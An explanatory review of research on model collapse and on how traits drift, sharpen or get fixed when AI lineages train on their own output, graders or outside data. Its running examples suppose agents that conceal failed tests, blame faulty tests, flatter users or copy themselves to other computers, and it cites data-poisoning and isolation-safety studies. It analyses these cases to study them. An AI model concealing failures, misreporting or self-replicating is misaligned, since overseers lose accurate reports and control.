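Suppose the learner sharpens with a temperature of 0.8. The odds of disclosure start at 7 to 3, and each generation raises them to the power 1.25 (1/0.8). The agents disclose about 93 per cent of failures after five generations and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. Under pure sampling, concealment would have taken over in three lineages in ten, but with sharpening, disclosure takes over in practically all of them because it started in the majority. Sharpening therefore produces directed change even if nobody has graded the transcripts.

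If the learner smooths, moving 1 per cent of the way towards an even split in each generation, the disclosure rate falls to 60 per cent after about 69 generations and then approaches 50 per cent. Neither behaviour ever dies out. Similarly, the Bayesian chains of Griffiths and Kalish end up at the learner's prior wherever they start.

A real network may smooth in some respects and sharpen in others. The Wikipedia chains appear to have done both, since their output became more predictable but also came to include text that the first model would never have produced. Results for digits or symbol sequences are a poor guide to the direction of the bias for a trait such as honesty, so researchers would have to measure it.

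### Keeping the old data

In the fully synthetic experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the earlier data are kept. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of stories for young children. Each trained model generated a new dataset of the same size. In one arm, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals. A new model was then trained from scratch on the resulting dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were outside data only in the sense that this lineage had not generated them.

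The main measure was cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. A model with nine million parameters started at 1.82. With replacement, its cross-entropy rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. The pattern was the same in models with up to about 125 million parameters.

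Accumulating data also means more training, which could explain the improvement. To control for this, the researchers ran a third condition in which the newest model generated the entire training set, which grew as fast as the accumulated data. The loss reached 2.18 by the fourth generation, so training on more of the newest model's output slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it.

In the same experiment, sharpening the output by sampling at a lower temperature made replacement much more damaging. When the models wrote their stories at a temperature of 0.3, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 18 for the chain sampled at the normal temperature of 1. Under accumulation, the loss stayed at 1.75 even at the low temperature, though those results cover only the first four generations.

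#### Where the factor π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where the model is a set of weights w that predicts a number y from several inputs x. The true weights are w*. The first generation sees T data points with random noise in y and estimates the weights. It then produces T new points from its own estimate, with fresh noise, and the next generation learns from those. If the inputs are independent with equal variance, the expected squared error after one fit is

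V = σ²d/(T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and d the number of inputs.

Under replacement, each model's weights equal its predecessor's plus a new error eₙ. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error after n generations is n × V, where V is the expected square of each new error. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved this, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues later adapted their framework.

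Under accumulation, the model fits all n batches together. Each batch uses the same inputs, so the result is simply the average of the weights that the batches would give separately. The first n − 1 batches average to the previous model's weights, wₙ₋₁, and the newest batch gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The average over all of them is

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

The newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pile, so its error moves the model by only 1/n as much. Squaring gives 1/n², and the expected error after n generations is

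V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < V × π²/6.

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so however long the lineage runs, each model's expected error is at most about 64 per cent higher than the first model's.

The control arm falls between the two. If the newest model generates a whole training set n times the usual size, the variance of its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/n². Added over generations, these terms form the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

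| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × V | 1 × V | 1 × V |
| 10 | 10 × V | 2.9 × V | 1.55 × V |
| 100 | 100 × V | 5.2 × V | 1.63 × V |
| 1,000 | 1,000 × V | 7.5 × V | 1.64 × V |

The same reasoning applies to the agents with failed tests. Suppose the first agent writes 200 transcripts, each successor adds 200 more, and every model learns from all the transcripts so far. A disclosure rate that starts at 70 per cent settles at a value typically about four percentage points from 70, however long the lineage continues. If each successor's transcripts replaced the earlier ones, the rate would eventually reach 0 or 100 per cent. No behaviour can vanish completely, because its old transcripts remain in the training data.

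This lineage is still a closed loop, so a population of AI systems could limit random drift by keeping its ancestors' transcripts and continuing to train on them, without human text or experiments. This would preserve the founding model's behaviour, good or bad. A steady supply of fresh data instead makes the founding model's influence fade, as happened in the fresh data loop of Alemohammad and colleagues.

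#### Errors that always point the same way

The regression argument that keeping old data bounds the drift assumes that errors are random and cancel out on average. If every generation also adds the same small bias b, the model under accumulation shifts by b/n in generation n, and these shifts add up. Starting from an unbiased first batch, the total shift after a thousand generations is about 6.5 × b. That is far less than the 999 × b under replacement, but it still grows without limit as the generations continue.

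This may explain the exception that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in their own experiments. They trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, and under replacement the faces converged on a single type. Under accumulation the error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. The researchers do not determine the cause, though a sharpening bias like the one Gilestro measured in the same type of network would produce this pattern.

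When given real photographs to compress and rebuild, the accumulating model reproduced the glasses and hats correctly, so it could still represent details that it had almost stopped generating. This suggests that a lineage of agents may still be capable of a behaviour that no longer appears in its ordinary transcripts.

### Where the claims conflict

Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that keeping earlier data avoids collapse. They even interpret the same graph differently. It shows that the distance between generated and real images in the synthetic augmentation loop for faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first group counts any increase in error as collapse, while the second counts only an increase without limit, so both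 can be right about this graph.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls collapse "mitigated" if the error levels off above that of the first generation, and "prevented" if later generations are no worse than the first. It counts accumulation as mitigation.

Some of the disagreement over the graph is empirical, however. The curves cover about six generations, and over so few generations a slow logarithmic rise can look much like a plateau. A longer run could show whether the error would have stayed level.

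The claim that collapse is inevitable doesn't contradict the accumulation result. Shumailov and colleagues prove it for lineages in which each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduce the decline under that condition. They disagree about whether future training will look more like this or more like training on data that accumulates across generations.

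The strong model collapse result sounds harder to reconcile. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues find that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Gilestro concludes that with any lasting synthetic share, larger training sets stop closing the gap to real data.

Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of an agent's training transcripts come from a source that discloses 70 per cent of failures, and the rest come from an old model that discloses 40 per cent. With few transcripts, the agent's disclosure rate depends heavily on chance. As more are added in the same proportions, the rate approaches 67 per cent rather than 70, because the extra data reduces random error but not the bias from the old model.

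Strong model collapse limits how much a model can gain from more data, but it does not imply that error grows from one generation to the next. A lineage could stay three points off permanently without getting worse. Strong model collapse is therefore compatible with the finding that error stays bounded when data accumulate across generations. The two would conflict only if "no collapse" meant that synthetic data are as good as real data, which the regression result does not show.

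Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues that conflicts more directly. In that study, a different image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. Gerstgrasser's group notes that this seems to have happened only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the existing dataset contained. The 1/n argument fails in that case because the newest output always makes up two thirds of the training set. But the group does not claim to have explained the difference.

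Schaeffer and colleagues also list the conditions they consider realistic for pretraining: more computing power, more and better data, synthetic data that accumulates alongside real data, and a shrinking proportion of real data. Under these conditions, they do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect some rare data and some modes to disappear, though they cannot say how many or how fast, and they think the relation between data and performance may change. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so this assessment comes partly from one side of the dispute.

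Their strongest reassurance is that total collapse would be slow. In a lineage that only resamples, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the training set multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original distribution. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

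That estimate does not apply to aims, because only the few transcripts that distinguish two aims count towards the sample. Sharpening can also happen before sampling loss does, and it took only fifteen generations in the digit autoencoder. Average error can stay low while a rare disposition disappears, just as glasses disappeared from the generated faces even when data accumulated.

### Whether a lineage keeps its data

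Critics object that the early experiments discarded old data between generations, whereas developers keep existing web text after training a model. This objection is fair for companies that pretrain on web text, but a population of autonomous systems might train on its own transcripts and have no such archive unless it maintained one. In current practice, pretraining data accumulates, but in reinforcement learning a model usually learns from attempts it has just made and then makes new ones, so most of the old attempts drop out.

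In that case only the weights carry over, since the next round usually starts from the current model. Inherited weights do not seem to be enough to prevent decline. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same model from round to round, and its test scores still fell.

A lineage that always trains on its entire history needs more computing power in every generation. There are intermediate options, and *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) classifies training loops by how each training set combines the original data, fresh data and the output of current and earlier generations. For example, a lineage could keep all its data but train each model on a random subset. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appears to stabilise under this scheme, though nobody has proved that it must.

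For agents that copy frequencies exactly, the scheme adds little drift. If each model learns from 200 transcripts chosen at random from the pile and then adds 200 of its own, the disclosure rate typically settles about five percentage points from where it started, compared with four if each model learns from the whole pile. A behaviour that one generation misses can also return later, because transcripts showing it are still in the pile.

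The choice of transcripts has to be random, though. More capable systems may rate their ancestors' work as clumsy and select recent transcripts instead. This would in effect replace the old data, even if the systems never deleted a file. Filtering old transcripts by quality could also remove the founder's aims along with its mistakes, particularly if an early model stopped to ask for permission where later ones finished the task without asking.

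An archive can preserve a behaviour only in situations it covers. If the first generations never had the chance to copy themselves to another computer, their transcripts contain no example of declining to do so. Later models would have to extrapolate, and whatever they happened to do would become the archive's first examples.

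## Data from outside the loop, and whether it can hold aims in place

An archive can restore only what the lineage once had, while data from outside can also restore a behaviour that is no longer in any model or file. A lineage needs very little outside data to keep its overall variety, but far more to protect something rare.

### How much outside data a lineage needs

Gilestro extends the Wright-Fisher model by adding m outside samples to the n samples that each generation inherits. The outside samples are fresh draws from a source that never changes. Diversity H, the chance that two draws from the same model differ, then stops falling and settles at

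H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the diversity of the source. When m is small beside n, this is almost exactly

H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1).

The size of the inherited sample no longer appears in the formula. One outside example per generation keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95 per cent, whether the model inherits two hundred examples or two million.

If each generation trains on n examples, m of them from outside the loop, the chance that two of the current model's outputs differ depends on m but hardly at all on n. Each output can be traced back through the training examples behind it. In each generation, the chance that the two lines meet in a single example is about 1/n, and if they do, the outputs match. The chance that either line leads to an outside sample is about 2m/n, and if one does, the outputs differ as often as two draws from the outside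 source. A larger n reduces both chances in the same proportion, so the outside sample still comes first about 2m times out of 2m + 1. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb for small animal populations, one migrant per generation.

In Gilestro's simulations of 100 lineages with 200 inherited samples each, diversity settled within half a per cent of the value given by the formula. It rose smoothly as m increased, and there was no threshold at which a lineage became safe. Setting a "minimum share" of real data therefore means choosing how much diversity to keep.

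The share of outside data still determines how fast they take effect. Suppose the agents that disclose 70 per cent of their failed tests start to receive transcripts from a source that discloses 40 per cent. On average, each generation multiplies the gap between the two rates by n/(n + m). With 200 inherited transcripts (n) and ten outside ones (m), half the gap closes in about 14 generations. With two million inherited transcripts and ten outside ones, it takes about 139,000. In both cases the average eventually settles at 40 per cent, so outside data hold a trait at the source's value, which may differ from the lineage's original value.

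Even when source and founder agree, the trait is held only loosely. If both disclose 70 per cent, the formula also gives the typical distance between one lineage's rate and the source's, provided that the inherited sample is much larger than m:

| Outside transcripts per generation | Share of the source's diversity kept | Typical distance from 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 26 points |
| 10 | 95% | 10 points |
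| 100 | 99.5% | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 1 point |

Ten transcripts preserve nearly all the variety, yet the disclosure rate keeps wandering by about ten points in either direction.

### Rare behaviours and uncovered topics

High diversity overall doesn't guarantee that any particular rare item survives. If an item makes up a share p of the source, the chance that at least one copy appears among m outside samples is

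1 − exp(−mp).

If each outside sample has probability p of containing an item, 1/p outside samples have about a 63 per cent chance of including it at least once. An item that appears once in ten thousand samples therefore needs about ten thousand outside samples in every generation for that chance, and about thirty thousand for a 95 per cent chance. Gilestro treats 1/p as a lower bound on the number needed, because a copy that arrives can still be lost when the next generation samples from the pool.

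The outside data also have to cover the right subject. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of drawing the same number of outside samples. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the samples came from that topic, compared with 7 per cent when the samples came evenly from all ten. A population that runs thousands of chemistry experiments would keep its rare chemical knowledge, but the results would contain almost nothing about when to tell a user that a test has failed.

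Some evidence from large language models supports the counting rule. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents planted in the pretraining data can install a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much other text as the smallest. The rule lets a few outside examples preserve a behaviour, but it would also let a few hostile examples introduce one.

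### When the share decides

The counting rule assumes a learner that reproduces the proportions in its data, so even one outside example has some effect. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study learners that choose the single rule with the fewest errors. In each round, a share α of the new labels comes from the previous model and the rest are correct. The learner keeps all its data from round to round and cannot tell which labels are which.

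The proof depends on one rare case. If the first training sample misses it, the first model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, every label the model later supplies for that case repeats the mistake, and the learner recovers only if correct labels catch up with the wrong ones. They may never do so when α, the share of labels that come from models, is above one half. A direct calculation from the random walk in the proof shows that the chance of a wrong first guess lasting forever is at least 2α − 1, which is 50 per cent when three quarters of the labels come from models.

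Outside data work more reliably when the learner only has to estimate a number, such as the mean of a trait that varies by degree. Amin and colleagues show that the error in such an estimate always shrinks towards zero as long as some outside data keep arriving, but it can shrink very slowly. When models produce 90 per cent of the data, the variance takes roughly 32 times as many rounds to halve.

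An aim is unlikely to be a mixture, so it probably resembles the single rule more than the average. If so, a few outside examples could keep a lineage's behaviour varied while the more numerous model outputs still determined its aims. For example, if the first model able to copy itself to another computer guessed that it should, its successors would be trained on many transcripts of models copying themselves and few of models declining to.

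Amin and colleagues also construct learners that escape the trap at any α below 1. One learner compares each label with the answer the previous model would have given. A label that disagrees must have come from outside, so the learner treats it as a correction, however rare such labels are. A population that recorded where its transcripts came from could identify the outside ones more easily. But the method works because the outside labels are assumed to be correct and the learner's goal is to match them.

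### Tests, proofs and other verifiers

Outside information can also come from checks on the lineage's own work, such as running a program's tests, putting a proof through a proof checker, or comparing a prediction with a measurement. The lineage still writes every training example, but the results of these checks determine which ones it keeps.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Model Collapse* how much such a verdict can add. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix (a set of numbers that describe how it stretches space) to within 1 per cent. Its usual answers were right 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2 per cent of the time, so the model often produced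 a correct answer but failed to pick it out.

They then trained new models on the first model's answers. With ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, the new model did worse than the model that had generated them. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

The verifier does not have to be perfect. For questions with two possible answers, suppose the generator is wrong a share e of the time, and the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct answers form the majority of what remains if (1 − e)φ > eψ, which is the same as

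e < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier learns the right rule below this breakdown point and the exact opposite above it. A generator that is wrong 70 per cent of the time can still train a good successor if the verifier keeps every correct answer and only a third of the wrong ones, because that leaves 30 correct answers for every 23 wrong ones.

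A more capable model is not always better at selecting training data. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and Feng and colleagues compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama-3, which writes better summaries, selected them about as well as chance. Llama-2's own selections produced a successor better than itself, partly because it was choosing among summaries of human-written articles it had not been trained on. Each experiment covered only one round of retraining, so the results don't show what happens when a verifier's mistakes recur in every generation.

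*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) analyzes filtering by a verifier in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the right answer, called its knowledge center, and accepts any sample close enough to it. Each round of filtering pulls the model towards that estimate. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges to the estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier only speeds up convergence. With a slightly biased verifier, the model first improves because filtering removes noise, then stalls or gets worse as the bias begins to dominate.

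An experiment with an image generator largely matched the theory. The generator started from 500 handwritten digits and went through 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output. When the verifier that did the filtering had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's distance from real digits on a standard measure fell to 21.2, not far above the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator's progress stalled early or reversed.

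#### Scoring against the world or against the group

When no external check exists, a population can only ask whether its members agree. Gilestro simulated 60 agents, each a string of 12 variable positions, adapting over 80 generations to a problem in which the value of one position depended on others. A setting g fixed how the simulation scored them:

score = g × true fitness + (1 − g) × agreement with the group.

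The complete system combined scoring against the truth, recombination of agents, and selection that protected unusual agents, and it came close to the best possible solution. Three other arms each removed one of these ingredients. Without recombination, the population got stuck on solutions that no small change could improve. Without protection for unusual agents, it settled too early on a worse solution. Without scoring against the truth (g = 0), it converged on a confident but wrong consensus.

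As Gilestro says, that last result is built into the simulation, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The other two arms are more informative because they show that scoring against the truth was not enough by itself. He did not vary the mutation and selection schemes, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. He also observes that whoever runs a population of models chooses the criterion they are selected on, whereas organisms do not choose what counts as survival. If no humans directed the population, the models would set that criterion themselves.

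### Correcting beliefs and correcting aims

Systems outside human control would still have to deal with the world. If a lineage acquired a false belief about battery chemistry, its batteries would fail, and the failures would show up in its data. Almost any aim that involves batteries requires working batteries, so the lineage would have a reason to correct the belief.

A changed aim does not cause the kind of failure that can expose a factual error. A ship may run aground and reveal an error in its chart, but it can also sail safely to the wrong port. A system that puts approval above accuracy can hold true beliefs about everything, including what its users like to hear, and better data would make it more effective at flattering them.

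The distinction has limits, because many aims are means to something else, and evidence can change those. A system that writes long reports because it expects them to please its users will stop if the reports annoy them, though it will still aim to please. Selection can also remove some aims, since a population whose members used all their computing power on a hopeless project would produce fewer successors. But selection favours aims that get copied, whether or not they resemble the original ones.

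Human text on the internet would give a population of AI systems plenty of evidence about human values, but how each system uses that evidence depends on its existing aims. For example, learning that people want to hear about failed tests leads a system to disclose them only if it already aims to do what people want. A system with different aims could use the same knowledge to conceal failures more carefully.

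Training offers a second route, because a language model also imitates the text it learns from. Transcripts of honest people can make a model disclose more often, whether or not it has an aim that gives it a reason to. The outside-data formula describes this kind of influence, which measurements and test results usually lack because they contain no behaviour to copy. But copying a behaviour may not determine the aim behind it, and none of the experiments above measured whether outside data kept an aim in place.

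### Three possible anchors for an aim

To keep an aim from drifting, a population of models would need a record of the original aim and a way to act on that record. The obvious records are archived human data, an old model and a written statement of the aim.

Adding archived human data to every training set would pull the systems' behaviour towards that of the people in the data. But an archive compiled before the systems existed would contain little about situations that only they face. A population could also use the archive to build a filter. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained on samples labelled in the first few rounds, so that its selections pull each later estimate back towards a stored reference. The proof requires the sampling noise to fade over time, and the paper applies the method to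 simple families of distributions such as the bell curve.

An old model has the advantage of fixed weights, and it could judge its successors' transcripts in new situations that an archive does not cover. But it might not understand the work of much more capable successors. The case of Llama-2 and Llama-3 also shows that a judge can choose badly among another model's outputs even when it is the stronger of the two.

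A written statement, such as "tell the user about every failed test", can cover cases that nobody recorded, but later models can interpret the same words differently. For example, a later model might not count a failure if it rates the test as badly designed, and continue to score itself as fully compliant.

All three anchors depend on a grader or on whoever decides to use them. A population could freeze the grader along with the record. Yi and colleagues' argument implies that the lineage would then tend towards whatever that grader accepts. This would hold the aim in place only as well as the grader can recognise it, and the lineage would adopt any error in the grader's standard.

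More likely, the population would replace the grader from time to time with a better model, as NVIDIA already does when it builds a judge from a checkpoint of the model under training. This weakens the anchor. Suppose a trait and the grader's standard both start at 0.3, and an accident of training moves the trait to 0.7. In each generation, the trait then moves a fifth of the way towards the standard. If the grader is frozen, the trait returns to 0.3. If the grader is rebuilt each generation, and its standard moves a twentieth of the way towards the current trait, the two meet at 0.38. The next accident then starts from 0.38, because the new grader retains no record of the original standard. Accidents in random directions would make the trait and standard wander together, and repeated pushes in one direction could move both a long way, even though they would closely agree most of the time.

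Comparing the new grader's verdicts with an old grader's on the same transcripts would reveal the shift, but the population would still need a reason to prefer the old verdicts. A lineage that values its original aims has that reason, but if its aims have already changed, it might see the old grader as a record of past mistakes.

### The isolation trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that no society of AI agents can combine continual self-evolution, complete isolation from human input, and unchanged safety. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

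The argument starts from an ideal distribution π*, which gives every possible text the probability it ought to have by human standards of safety. Isolation means that each generation depends only on the one before, with no fresh information about π*. Information theory then gives

I(π*; generation t + 1) ≤ I(π*; generation t),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot add any.

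The inequality is sound, but it allows the two sides to be equal. A generation that copied its predecessor exactly would lose nothing. A lineage could also keep the founder's weights on a disk while it trained successors and still be isolated in the ordinary sense. The population would then retain all the founder's information about human values, however much the newest model had changed. One remedy Wang and colleagues propose relies on such a copy. It checks each generation against the original model and rolls back if the generation has moved too far.

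We also can't infer from a loss of information which way aims move. Suppose that people want either full disclosure of failed tests or silence about them, with equal probability, and that the founder does whichever they want. Its behaviour then carries one bit of information about human wishes. A successor that always does the opposite carries the same bit and is wrong every time. A successor that always discloses, regardless of what people want, carries no information, yet it is right half the time and behaves perfectly if people do in fact want disclosure.

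To argue that safety gets worse, Wang and colleagues also assume that when a training sample is missing a kind of safe output and everything similar to it, that kind tends to become less probable in the next model. Rare safe outputs then fade, and the distance from π* grows, which they measure as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π* to the model. They acknowledge that this divergence can grow whether the lost probability goes to unsafe outputs or to other safe ones.

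The measure can count a repetitive but harmless model as having lost far more "safety" than a dangerous one. Suppose there are a hundred equally good safe answers to a question. One model gives the first of them 99 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over the others. It is never unsafe, but its divergence is 4.5. A second model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten and otherwise chooses equally among the hundred safe ones, and its divergence is only 0.1. The theorem therefore supports the prediction that behaviour will narrow, which already follows from the mathematics of sampling, but it does not show whether the narrowed behaviour would be safe.

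Their experiments do show systems becoming more harmful. They ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning, and in the other, agents talked and stored summaries in a shared memory. Both became easier to trick into answering dangerous requests and less accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale.

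The Moltbook cases are weaker evidence about lineages. Agents there elaborated a joke religion about lobsters and joined in with a thread on destroying civilisation, but they were responding to the posts in front of them, and no successors were trained on the results. The Qwen3-8B experiments are more relevant, and the models did become less safe during them. Isolation could have caused this, but further training on narrow tasks might have had the same effect even with people involved. Wang and colleagues compare the two isolated systems only with each other, and separating these explanations would require a matching system with outside feedback.

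## What happens when a grader selects the training data

A grader removes variants according to a score, whereas random sampling removes them regardless of what they are. The lineage loses variety either way, but with a grader it also shifts toward outputs that score well.

### How a small preference compounds

Many image generators offer several pictures for one request, and the user keeps a favourite. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of selection mathematically. In each generation, the current model produces pools of K candidates. The grader gives each candidate x a score r(x), called its reward, and picks one candidate from each pool with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). The next model trains only on the picks, and the theory assumes that it reproduces their proportions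 exactly.

From one generation to the next, the share of an answer x changes by the factor

K × exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rivals],

averaged over the rivals it might meet. In a large pool, the bottom line comes close to K times the model's average value of exp(r). K then cancels, which leaves

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r).

The average is the same for every answer, so the new shares are proportional to p(t) × exp(r). After t generations, the shares are proportional to p(0) × exp(t × r). A fixed difference in score therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor each generation.

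If 1 per cent of a model's answers are of one kind, and the grader favours that kind two to one over the alternative, the odds start at 1 to 99 and double each generation. After seven generations they are 128 to 99, so the rare answer makes up 56 per cent of the output, and after fourteen, more than 99 per cent. Smaller pools of candidates slow this down. If the grader compares only two candidates at a time, the rare answer is chosen in two out of three comparisons with the alternative. Its share at first grows by a third per generation, and it takes sixteen generations to pass one half.

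Under sampling alone, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes over about one lineage in a hundred. With the two-to-one grader and 200 transcripts per generation, it takes over about 96 in a hundred, by a rough calculation. The other four lose the behaviour by chance in the first few generations, while it is still rare.

The same arithmetic applies to the agents that disclose 70 per cent of their failed tests. If a grader gives double weight to transcripts that mention no failure, concealment rises from 30 to 93 per cent in five generations. This can happen even if nobody wants concealment, because the grader may give lower marks to reports that contain bad news.

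### Where the lineage ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every generation by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest score within the first model's reach. The average keeps rising as long as the model's answers differ in score. It approaches the maximum, and the variance of the scores goes to zero.

Their main theorem is that the lineage converges to its own starting distribution restricted to the highest-scoring answers, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. For example, suppose the first agent reports a failed test plainly 60 per cent of the time, reports it with an apology 10 per cent, says nothing 20 per cent, and blames a faulty test 10 per cent. If the grader gives equal top marks to silence and to blaming the test, the lineage ends with two thirds silence and one third blame, the same two-to-one ratio as in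 the first agent. Ten lineages with the same grader and the same founder would all end this way, whereas under drift they would have diverged.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The scores have an upper limit, and the grader never changes them.
- The first model gives the top-scoring answers, taken together, a probability above zero. If it only comes arbitrarily close to the top score, the average still approaches the maximum, but the distribution keeps shrinking and never settles in the theorem's sense.
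- No outside data enter after the start.
- Each model reproduces the selected distribution exactly, so there is no sampling loss.

With finite samples, the last condition fails, and drift will eventually remove either silence or blame. A real grader is also unlikely to score two answers exactly equally. If it weights one answer only 1 per cent above another, the favoured answer grows from 1 per cent of the output to half in about 460 generations. In a long lineage, a grader's incidental preferences could matter as much as the qualities it was supposed to reward.

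Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images, and a selection rule based on a score kept 2,500 for further training. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. Although this rule did not target any particular class, the ten classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal, presumably because some classes were easier for the classifier to recognise.

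### Outside data against a grader

Outside data work differently against selection than against sampling loss. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive the exact endpoint when the grader is fixed, the pool is large and the share of unselected reference data is constant. The table applies their result to the two-to-one grader, with a source that gives the favoured answer 1 per cent of the time.

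| Share of outside data in each generation | Final share of the favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 98% |

The favoured answer's share doubles in the selected part of the data, but the answer can spread from a low level only if that part makes up more than half of the total. Ten outside examples per generation kept 95 per cent of the source's diversity against drift, even alongside two million inherited ones, because sampling loss weakens as the training set grows. The effect of a grader's preference does not weaken in this way, so with this grader the same ten examples would leave the disfavoured answer at about one in 100,000.

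Ferbach and colleagues also bound how far a lineage can move from the reference data, but the bound applies only if the model-made share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the pool size. With pools of four, more than three quarters of the data would have to come from outside the lineage. In their experiment, a third of each training set was selected model output and the rest was real data. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

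The choice of outside data matters as well. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four image classes above 8 per cent each under a grader that initially favoured aeroplanes. When half the training data came from outside, drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four fell below the target. They all stayed above it when only a third came from outside but was weighted towards those four classes. Protecting a behaviour from a population's own grader would therefore require first knowing which behaviour was at risk.

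### How much variety preference training removes

Selection can also narrow a model within a single training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximise its average score, minus β times its divergence from the starting model. The best solution is proportional to

starting model × exp(r/β).

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t generations of selection from a large pool give the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t. One RLHF run at β = 0.1 therefore narrows a model as much as ten generations of selection with the same scores.

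This can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of fitting scores to comparisons, makes exp(r) 1.5 times as large for A as for B. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, and it gives A 98 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) presents this overrepresentation of the majority as a reason RLHF reduces variety. Even a choice between synonyms, which nobody cares much about, can become almost fixed.

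*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Kirk and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, for the finding that preference training makes a model's output less varied than its base model's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others during training on preference pairs. It also finds that additional fine-tuning can bring variety closer to that of a target dataset, whether the model starts out too uniform or too varied. Lost variety can therefore sometimes be restored, at least while suitable data are available.

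Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured something closer to a trait. They took survey questions that divide the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters in five ways. On reworded versions of the training questions, all five made the models' answers more lopsided than the training data.

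Supervised fine-tuning alone was among the methods that amplified traits most, although it involves no grader. Some of the narrowing attributed to preference training may therefore come from the learner's own sharpening. Training sequences that ended in reinforcement learning amplified traits least, and amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues studied successive stages of training in one model, so their results don't show how much a trait would grow over many generations.

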